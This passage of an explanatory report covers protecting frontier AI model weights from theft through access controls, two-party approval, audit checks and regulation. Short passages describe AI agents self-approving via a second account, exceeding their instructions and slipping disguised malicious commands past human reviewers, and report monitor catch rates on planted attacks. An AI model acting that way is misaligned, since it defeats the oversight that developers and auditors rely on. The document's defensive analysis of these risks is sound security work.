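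Anthropic has a partial answer to this. A criminal who hijacks Carla's account has her permissions but can't easily impersonate her when the approver phones, whereas Carla can explain her request and be believed. Two-party control may therefore stop many account hijackers but still fail against a dishonest employee. This works only if approvers contact the requester. The critics are right if approvers just click "approve" on a plausible form, because the criminal then gets access as easily as the employee.

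The critics also rejected both of Anthropic's reasons. They argued that other groups have their own motives for stealing a valuable model, and that once it has spread, it may reach people who want weapons. A stolen model that can do research could also speed up a less careful developer. The same standard also had to last until models reached the next, much higher threshold. These objections seem good, especially to the second reason, because a model that can replace a junior researcher is plainly worth stealing.

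Critics also found the timing suspicious, because if Anthropic's controls already met the old standard, the company had no obvious need to relax that standard a week before relying on it. They acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old standard but cost too much to keep. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct. The critics also conceded that most other developers had promised less.

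### The dispute over hosting partners

A later dispute concerned people Anthropic doesn't employ. ASL-3 is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams, and Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop or sell AI models. A critic argued that an executive at one of these companies could order staff to take the weights from a running machine, so Anthropic was probably not meeting its own standard. The critic thought such a theft unlikely and was mainly concerned with whether the policy meant what it seemed to mean.

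If a hosting partner's staff are "insiders" and can get access to the machines, the 2025 footnote excludes them. The critic guessed that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

Anthropic staff replied publicly. A member of the security team wrote that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the company deployed its models, including cloud providers, and that it had made no exceptions. Another employee first answered that the May revision put the scenario out of scope. He later said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and didn't know why the wording was broader. His impression was that the company was well protected against partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. He added that this was not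 his decision and that he would push for clearer wording.

Under the broad reading, the standard doesn't cover anyone who can get at the machines, including many people Anthropic has never vetted. The narrow reading includes these people, so Anthropic has to show that it can stop them. Another participant pointed to cloud hardware, reviewed by an outside firm, that gives the provider's own operators no way to read a customer's data. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long history of defeating such protections. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence about the machines that run Claude.

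A policy that counts only authorized access will miss an engineer who currently has no permission but can request it. It will likewise miss a technician who isn't allowed to read the weights but can open the machine that holds them.

### What the policy says now

The dispute over the footnote is partly out of date, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the ASL label for existing protections but no longer sets future requirements as a list of controls, an approach the company had found too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument should cover.

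Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, now has a stricter recommendation on insiders. Developers of very capable models should be able to argue that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not do significantly more to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require limits on all employees and contractors, including the chief executive. The recommendation applies once models can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

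This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it alone. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. That would help detect someone like Carla, who collects permissions over a week, provided the search links her two requests, but she may already have taken the weights by then.

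Anthropic's February 2026 risk report repeated the 2025 definition for the protections in use today, including the words about requesting time-limited access. The August report still left sophisticated insiders out of scope, although it also still listed two-party approval among the controls. Anthropic therefore does not claim that its approval process protects the weights from the people who can use that process. This is a more honest account of their access than a duty matrix that lists them as having none.

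### How many people should be able to approve

Suppose an attacker controls each account with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. "Controls" can mean that the attacker has stolen the login or bribed its owner. If any one of n people can approve a request, the chance that the attacker controls at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^n.

| People who can approve | Chance that at least one is compromised |
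|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 50 | 39% |

The attacker also needs an account that can make the request. With 25 eligible requesters and a separate pool of 50 approvers, the chance that the attacker has at least one account of each kind is 22% × 39%, or about 9%. With 2 approvers, it is about 0.4%. Adding an approver takes one click, and teams tend to do it whenever a request has had to wait, so the pool can grow from 2 to 50 without anyone deciding that it should.

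The calculation assumes that the requester can choose the approver. If the system picks one of the 50 at random, the chance that it picks a compromised one is only 1%. But the attacker can try again. If one of the 50 is compromised, the chance of reaching that person at least once in 20 requests is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Random choice therefore works only if the system also limits repeated requests and shows each approver the earlier refusals.

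The risks to the approvers' accounts are unlikely to be independent. All the approvers may use the same make of laptop, the same login service and the same help desk, so one flaw could give an attacker all their accounts at once. If each account has a 1% risk of compromise, but half of that risk comes from a single event that compromises everyone, the chance of all the accounts being compromised together is at least 0.5%.

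| | Independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 50 approvers is compromised | 39% | 23% |
| At least one of 2 approvers is compromised | 2% | 1.5% |
| At least one of 50, if the requester is already compromised | 39% | 61% |
| At least one of 2, if the requester is already compromised | 2% | 50% |

Correlation lowers the first two figures because accounts now tend to be compromised together instead of on many separate occasions. The last two figures matter more, since an attacker who is making requests already has one account. Cutting the pool from 50 to 2 then reduces the chance only from 61% to 50%, so a small pool gives little protection against a shared weakness. The approver's login has to be hard to take over by the same means as the requester's. This could mean a separate device for approvals, a security key touched for each approval, and different administrators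 who can reset the login.

Two approvers are also too few for practical reasons. If each is away a fifth of the time, both are away 4% of the time, and staff will then use the emergency route. An attacker who knows that only two people can approve access can concentrate on them. A pool of about five approvers, from more than one team, is a reasonable compromise for the invented developer's weights.

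These figures hold only if honest approvers always refuse malicious requests. Suppose each honest approver approves one 10% of the time, and a refused requester can ask the next approver. With 2 approvers, the chance that a malicious request succeeds is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9)^2, or about 21%, and with 50 it is over 99%. Making the first refusal final reduces it to about 11% in both cases. Careless approval is a much larger risk here than compromised approvers, so a developer gains more from giving approvers time and information than from reducing their number.

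### A request process that preserves the division

The system should compare each request with the person's current and past grants. Let held(u) be every permission that u has now or has had during a look-back period. The system grants permission p only if

C ⊈ held(u) ∪ {p}, for every conflict set C.

Carla's request on Thursday fails this test because she read the weights on Monday. The look-back period should last as long as a hidden copy would be useful, which for weights means until the model is no longer worth stealing. If the period were 30 days, a thief could copy the weights and make the second request on day 31. The check has to run when the permission takes effect, because two requests Carla files at the same moment might both pass if the system checks them only on arrival. It also has to include permissions she has used through service accounts and AI agents.

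Over time, this rule divides staff into groups. Anyone who has read a model's weights can't change outbound rules during that model's lifetime, and network administrators can't read the weights. At the invented developer, this affects 25 readers and a few network administrators, which seems a small burden. A start-up with four engineers would soon run out of eligible people and have to rely on the substitutes for small teams.

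The system should refuse any request that would complete a conflict set rather than pass it to an approver with a warning, because approvers learn to click through warnings. The work can still go ahead if Carla describes the site she needs and a network administrator who has never read the weights checks the change and makes it. The administrator should question why her job needs an outside connection at all.

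Carla's closest colleague can best judge whether she needs the weights, but is also the most likely to approve her request as a favour. For weights, the developer can therefore split the decision between two approvers. Someone responsible for the work confirms the need, and someone from another team who is responsible for the weights judges the risk. The system picks the second approver, excluding anyone who reports to Carla and anyone whose requests she has approved in the past month. If the requester is a contractor, both approvers should be employees.

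The approver should see the exact file or system, the task it is for, how long the access would last, Carla's other permissions, her recent requests and any refusals. For access to weights, the approver should also confirm the request by calling her on a number already on file. These checks take time, so the developer has to keep the number of requests down. If the 25 readers each ask twice a month and five people share the approvals, each approver gets ten requests a month, which take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. Low-risk permissions can stay automatic as long as they belong to no conflict set.

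It is better to approve a specific action than a session. If Carla is approved to read the weights for four hours, she can do anything with the file, including copy it. She could instead be approved to run a specific version of the loading test on those weights and get back the error messages. The approver reads the test, the system records a fingerprint of the code, and any later edit cancels the approval. The job runs under its own identity, so Carla never gets permission to read the file.

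Second-person review slows work more than any other part of the design. Researchers often don't know what they will need to run until they have seen the previous result, so having someone else inspect every command would slow them badly. Most routine tasks can become small fixed services that reviewers approve once, like the one that returned the contractor's timings. For the remaining exploratory work, the developer can approve a session in an environment with no outgoing connections and have a second person check any files before they leave. That person has to open the files, because a list of file names would not reveal weights saved as test results.

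No one should be able to request the power to set approval policy. A few named people hold that duty, any change needs two of them, and none of them can request another duty in the matrix. The policy includes the list of approvers, the conflict sets, the look-back period and the code of the request system. The administrators who run that system need the same limits, or they can grant themselves any duty. An AI model's suggestions about roles or approvals should go to a person and not change any of these settings.

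An AI agent can write a convincing justification and send a hundred access requests in the time a person takes to send one. The system should count an agent's requests, refusals and grants as those of the person it works for, and limit how many requests the agent can make. It should accept an approval only from a named employee who touches a physical security key, so that an agent can't use a second account to approve its own requests.

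### Emergency access

Any approval process will sometimes be unavailable. The login service may fail at night, or both approvers on duty may be unreachable while the model is down for every customer. A developer needs a planned way to bypass normal approval, or staff will improvise one and leave it in place.

Emergency access should allow little beyond restoring service. Fixing most urgent faults means restarting a machine, reversing a change or redirecting traffic. Reading the weights is rarely urgent, so the emergency account shouldn't be able to do it. Nor should the account be able to change approval policy or delete logs. If a developer must give one emergency account wide powers, it can have different people hold the account's password and security key.

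Using the emergency account should alert the security team and the owner of the affected system within minutes. The permission should expire automatically after a few hours. It also has to count in held(u) like any other grant, since otherwise someone who was refused access could get it by declaring an emergency.

On the next working day, somebody who didn't use the access reviews it. The reviewer compares the commands with the fault that justified them, checks that temporary changes, such as a new network route, have been removed, and has the password replaced. If the commands went beyond the fault, the security team investigates. Engineers who acted honestly and reasonably should have nothing to fear from this review, because otherwise others will hesitate during a real outage.

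The reviewer should also find out why normal approval didn't work. Suppose staff at the hypothetical developer use emergency access 12 times in a quarter, and 9 of those cases involve the same slow approval for restarting jobs. Since restarting jobs is ordinary work and gives nobody access to the weights or a way to move them out, the developer should let staff do it through a small service that needs no approval. That would leave three emergencies, few enough for somebody to read every command.

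## Checking that the controls work

An auditor or regulator can use six checks to find out whether people follow the written access rules, and a board member can ask for the results each quarter. The order matters because the later checks rely on an accurate list of who has an account.

| Check | What to collect | Result that signals failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconcile accounts with people | Every account, the payroll and each vendor's current staff list | A working account with no current owner |
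| 2. Find logins that avoid the second factor | 30 days of login records from every entrance, and the list of exceptions | A login that the list doesn't cover, or any such login by an account that can reach weights |
| 3. Compute obtainable permissions | Current permissions, the request rules and a year of past decisions | Anyone who could obtain a whole conflict set |
| 4. Submit improper test requests | The approvers' decisions on at least 30 tests | Approval of any test request for weights, or for a permission that completes a conflict set |
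| 5. Time a contractor's removal | The last working hour, and the last moment each credential worked | A credential that outlives the agreed limit |
| 6. Rehearse losing the VPN gateway | A timed record of a planned shutdown | Responders can't get in, or get in without a security key |

### Running the checks

For the first check, the auditor should get the vendor's staff list directly from the vendor and watch an administrator export the accounts, since a list prepared for an audit can leave out entries that would reveal a problem. The export has to cover every system with its own accounts, including the cloud console and the relay host. The auditor then matches accounts to people and people to accounts, because the totals can agree even when the names don't. The invented developer could have 346 accounts for its 346 people even though ten accounts belong to people who have left and ten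 contractors borrow a colleague's login. An account that matches no current person probably wasn't closed when its owner left, and a person who works every day without an account is probably using somebody else's.

In the second check, the auditor repeats the developer's count of logins made without a security key. This count misses login methods that nobody has used and login points that aren't recorded, so the auditor should also take a test account to each login point, choose "try another way" and see whether a text message is enough to get in. The auditor should then phone the help desk, report a lost key and see whether staff grant access without it.

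The third check needs a short program to calculate obt(u), the set of permissions that each person holds or could get by asking. If the request system automatically refuses anything that would complete a conflict set, the program should do the same. It should treat a permission with few past requests as obtainable, because there is too little evidence that approvers would refuse it. The program should also list the route to each conflict set. If it found that 212 of the 346 people could obtain both the weights and control of the outbound rules, and that most routes went through the same project team, changing that team's permissions would fix most of the problem.

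The fifth check can use real departures. Suppose a contractor finishes at 5 p.m. on Monday, the vendor reports it at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and an administrator disables the login at 4:30 p.m. that day. The login was disabled after 23.5 hours, within the 28 hours allowed by a 24-hour notice rule and a 4-hour closing rule. But if an API key that the contractor created still works at 5 p.m. on Friday, the removal has taken at least 96 hours. Measuring from the vendor's notice would leave out the vendor's delay. Reporting the median would hide the slowest removals, because if nine take 2 hours each and one takes 300, the median is 2 hours. The developer can also have a test contractor "leave" on a day the administrators don't know about, and keep trying all of the contractor's credentials until none of them works.

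For the last check, the developer shuts down the VPN gateway at an agreed hour, as it would if attackers were exploiting a flaw in it. The auditor times how long staff take to save the logs, disconnect the gateway and end the open sessions. The auditor also watches how the people who would respond to an attack regain access. Somebody may open a temporary route for a colleague during the rehearsal, so the auditor should return the next day to see whether it is still open.

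### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Suppose approvers at the invented developer refuse 5 of 1,000 requests. They may be approving everything without reading it, but the figure alone can't show this. If nobody refuses a proper request by mistake, then

share refused = share improper × share of improper requests that approvers catch.

A 0.5% refusal rate could mean that approvers catch every improper request or only a tenth of them, depending on whether 0.5% or 5% of requests are improper. Improper requests might be rare for innocent reasons. Staff learn what approvers will accept, and a system that automatically rejects ineligible requests leaves little for a person to refuse.

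An auditor can estimate the share of improper requests that approvers catch by submitting test requests that should all be refused and counting the refusals. Approvers who catch only 90% of improper requests would refuse 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time, so if they refuse all 30, their catch rate is probably higher than 90%. Five refusals out of five would be much weaker evidence, because approvers with a 90% catch rate would refuse all five 59% of the time.

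Each test needs a fault that a careful approver could find, such as a task that doesn't exist or a second request like Carla's on Thursday. The system should send any approved test to a decoy file, so that nobody gains real access. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. An approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the auditor also has to record how many proper requests each approver refuses. Punishing individuals for a missed test would encourage blanket refusal, so it is more useful to ask what the approver could see and how many other requests were waiting.

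Anthropic's experience with coding agents supports this approach. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concedes that when staff review the commands an agent wants to run, even a simply disguised malicious command can get past them. It thinks this is probably because almost every review finds nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. People who approve access requests are in much the same position. Anthropic also uses an AI supervisor to check agents' actions, and tested it with planted attacks. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 attacks in one set and all 37 in another. It also caught all five in a set of altered real cases, but that is weak evidence, because a supervisor that caught only 55% of such attacks would catch all five about one time in twenty. Anthropic's published description of two-party approval doesn't include a detection rate for the people who approve access to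 weights.

A check that finds nothing new may be redundant, or it may be unable to detect the faults it is meant to catch. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals updated in October 2026, describes a review of sampled training data that found nothing the company's other reviews had missed. Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That may have been sensible, but the roadmap doesn't mention testing the review with planted faults, which would have shown whether it could detect them.

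### How many past grants to read

Test requests show how approvers behave now. To find out what they have already let through, the auditor reads a random sample of past grants. If a share p of all grants is improper, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 2% and n = 50, this probability is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To reach 95%, the auditor needs n to be at least 149, the smallest value for which 0.98^n is below 0.05.

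| Share of grants that are improper | Chance that a sample of 50 contains one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |

Reading 149 grants at five minutes each takes about 12 hours. Finding no improper grants in a sample of 50 offers limited reassurance, because an auditor would get that result about 36% of the time even if 2% of all grants were improper.

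The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every improper grant they read. If they spot only half, a true rate of 2% will look like 1%, and the sample has to double to 299. The formula also assumes that the grants far outnumber the sample. At the hypothetical developer, the 25 people who can read the weights make about 600 requests a year, and an auditor could read all of them in 50 hours. That would be better than sampling, because a single bad grant could let someone steal the model.

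A more serious weakness of sampling single grants is that an auditor could draw both of Carla's grants and pass them, because each was reasonable on its own. The auditor should therefore sample people and read every grant each person received during the look-back period. A program can check all 346 people for known conflict sets.

### Binding duties

Two laws impose duties here, and both leave the choice of access controls largely to the developer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall.

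California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, however a company's own policy defines them. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

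The law requires a developer to follow its published framework and bans materially false or misleading statements about it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose framework requires two people to approve each request for the weights has to do that. An auditor has little to test if the framework only requires "appropriate access controls", so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

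SB 53 also requires developers to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, unauthorized access to model weights or theft of them counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

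### Voluntary codes and guidance

The most detailed list of access measures is in the EU's code of practice. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show this in another way. The security appendix of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes these measures:

- multi-factor authentication and restrictions on sharing accounts and devices;
- a register of every device and location that stores model weights;
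- explicit authorization of each person and program that can reach unreleased weights, with a check at least every six months;
- limits on output rate, and on how many people can reach the weights other than through a hardened interface;
- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control it;
- frequent attack exercises and "periodic personnel integrity testing".

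The background-check wording covers permissions people could obtain as well as those they already hold, so the third check produces the list of people to screen. The code doesn't define integrity testing, but making improper requests as a test is a reasonable form of it.

The appendix doesn't mention separation of duties or a second person's approval. It also doesn't require a phishing-resistant second factor or set a deadline for closing a contractor's account. If the six-monthly check is the only safeguard, a former contractor could keep access for nearly half a year. A developer could apply every listed measure and still let one person collect a whole conflict set.

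Signatories can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change to the EU's AI Office. They must also define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. According to the copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the security commitment doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. As downloadable models improve, the commitment will stop applying to more closed models.

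American guidance has concentrated on AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents exceed their instructions ("super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI). The agencies recommend least privilege for agents, a strict list of permitted destinations, a monitored gateway for any network access the agents need, and particular attention to channels through which somebody could copy weights. They also recommend drills, outside auditors, and testing the controls with both people and AI before relying on them. Most of this advice would also suit contractors, but the agencies define an incident as an action that nobody instructed the agent to take, so the definition excludes a contractor using an agent to steal something.

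NIST's more general work is unfinished. It published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile* in December 2025 and was still analysing more than 1,400 comments the following spring, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is the project most relevant to access, because it will adapt the agency's control catalogue to AI. In October 2026 the project still listed security controls for AI developers as a proposed topic, and its only draft overlay was the January outline for predictive AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, and the government intends it as the basis for an international standard.

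Until these agencies finish, an auditor who wants a specific test has to take it from the developer's own promises, the contract with the vendor or the general SP 800-53 catalogue.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU code. Anthropic published its February risk report under its own safety policy and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Comparing the two is therefore a little unfair to OpenAI, because its lawyers had more reason to keep the document short.

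| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 framework | Anthropic, February 2026 risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor | Multi-factor authentication, kind not given | Hardware keys tied to specific domains |
| Approval of access to weights | More than one party | A second employee, with some details withheld |
| Devices | Controls on "device" risks, without details | Only approved devices that Anthropic manages |
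| Length of privileged sessions | Not given | One hour before a new login |
| Outgoing data | Restricted by default where models run; interfaces to weights are rate-limited | Limits on transfer rates, figures not given |
| Contractors | Screening and regular training | Not among the ten listed controls |
| Review of who has access | "Regular", interval not given | Not among the ten listed controls |
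| Attackers it doesn't claim to stop | Not given | Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers |

Anthropic gives an auditor more to test than OpenAI does. For example, it says that privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour, which an auditor could check in an afternoon. Anthropic also names the attackers its protections don't cover. OpenAI's public summary doesn't, although the EU code requires signatories to define them. OpenAI covers contractor screening and access reviews, which Anthropic's list leaves out, but gives no figures for either.

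Neither company discloses how many people can request access to the weights, how long a grant lasts or how often approvers refuse.

Anthropic's roadmap adds dated goals. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have its planned central logs of development work in place, with AI searching them. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, a goal it could meet without making the most important one. The roadmap also logs changes, so outsiders can see when a goal slips. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years and postponed its project on them by four and a half months. By October, it had prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. However, most of the effort had gone into measuring lost productivity, and the company had not focused on matching physical security.

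### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Both companies refer to SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which large customers commonly ask for. A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, rather than on a single day. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an outside body found that the company has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting faults.

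These audits are worth having because they cover much of the ordinary work behind the first and fifth checks, such as approving new accounts and removing old ones. Both standards also address separation of duties. A developer that can't pass the audits is unlikely to protect its weights well.

But the company sets the boundaries of the audit, which might include the customer product and exclude the research cluster. A SOC 2 report can also exclude suppliers, such as a labelling vendor or hosting partner. Neither standard limits how many people can read model weights, requires hardware keys or specifies which attackers the company should withstand.

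SOC 2 auditors also test approval in a way that can miss the main problem. If the control is "a second employee approves each request for the weights", they typically check a sample of grants for recorded approvals. An approval given without reading the request passes, and so do both of Carla's. A small sample can also easily miss grants that have no approval. If 2% of grants lacked one, a sample of 25 would include such a grant only about 40% of the time.

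OpenAI reports SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, but its framework doesn't describe their scope. Anthropic describes its programme as broadly aligned with both standards and with ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, and as "extending" them to address risks to model weights. This suggests Anthropic didn't consider the standards sufficient for weights. A customer or board member should ask for the full SOC 2 report and check which systems it covers, which suppliers it excludes and what exceptions the auditor found.

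### What an outsider can verify

The public can confirm that a framework exists, compare its versions and ask whether a certificate is valid, but these checks don't show whether an approver would refuse a bad request. A developer can also be wrong about its own systems. Anthropic's February report, for example, overlooked the contractor platforms that were running without biological filters.

The EU's AI Office sees more, because signatories must give it their full report on a model by the time they put the model on the market. They can redact only what national security law requires. They can take up to 15 more business days if they send an interim report and the office considers them to be acting in good faith. The full report must describe the security measures and include any available reports from independent security reviews. It is still mostly the developer's own account, so the office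 should also ask for the results of the six checks.

Anthropic says in its roadmap that it redacts its public documents to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The second reason is a good one for withholding some details, because a thief who knows the alarm threshold for outgoing data can stay below it, and one who knows the approvers' names can target them. But Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, so withholding details from the public does little against a dishonest employee.

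Security is a weaker reason for withholding totals. An attacker gains little from learning that 25 people can obtain the weights, or that the slowest removal of a contractor's access last quarter took 20 hours, while a regulator or customer learns a good deal. Poor results are harder to publish because they would reveal a weakness. The developer could give those to an auditor immediately and to the public once it has fixed the fault. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its framework must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could compare what the developer wrote with what it did.

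Outsiders get their best evidence from people the developer lets in to test the controls. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than usual, and planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work, including how to fund the evaluators and protect their independence. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms.

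The critics are partly right about access controls. Reconciling user accounts and timing how quickly access is removed are ordinary audit tasks that established firms do for banks, and they require little knowledge of AI. Testing whether an agent can evade its monitor is a newer skill, and the small organisations may well be better at it. A developer could hire both, and should let each auditor choose the samples and test dates.
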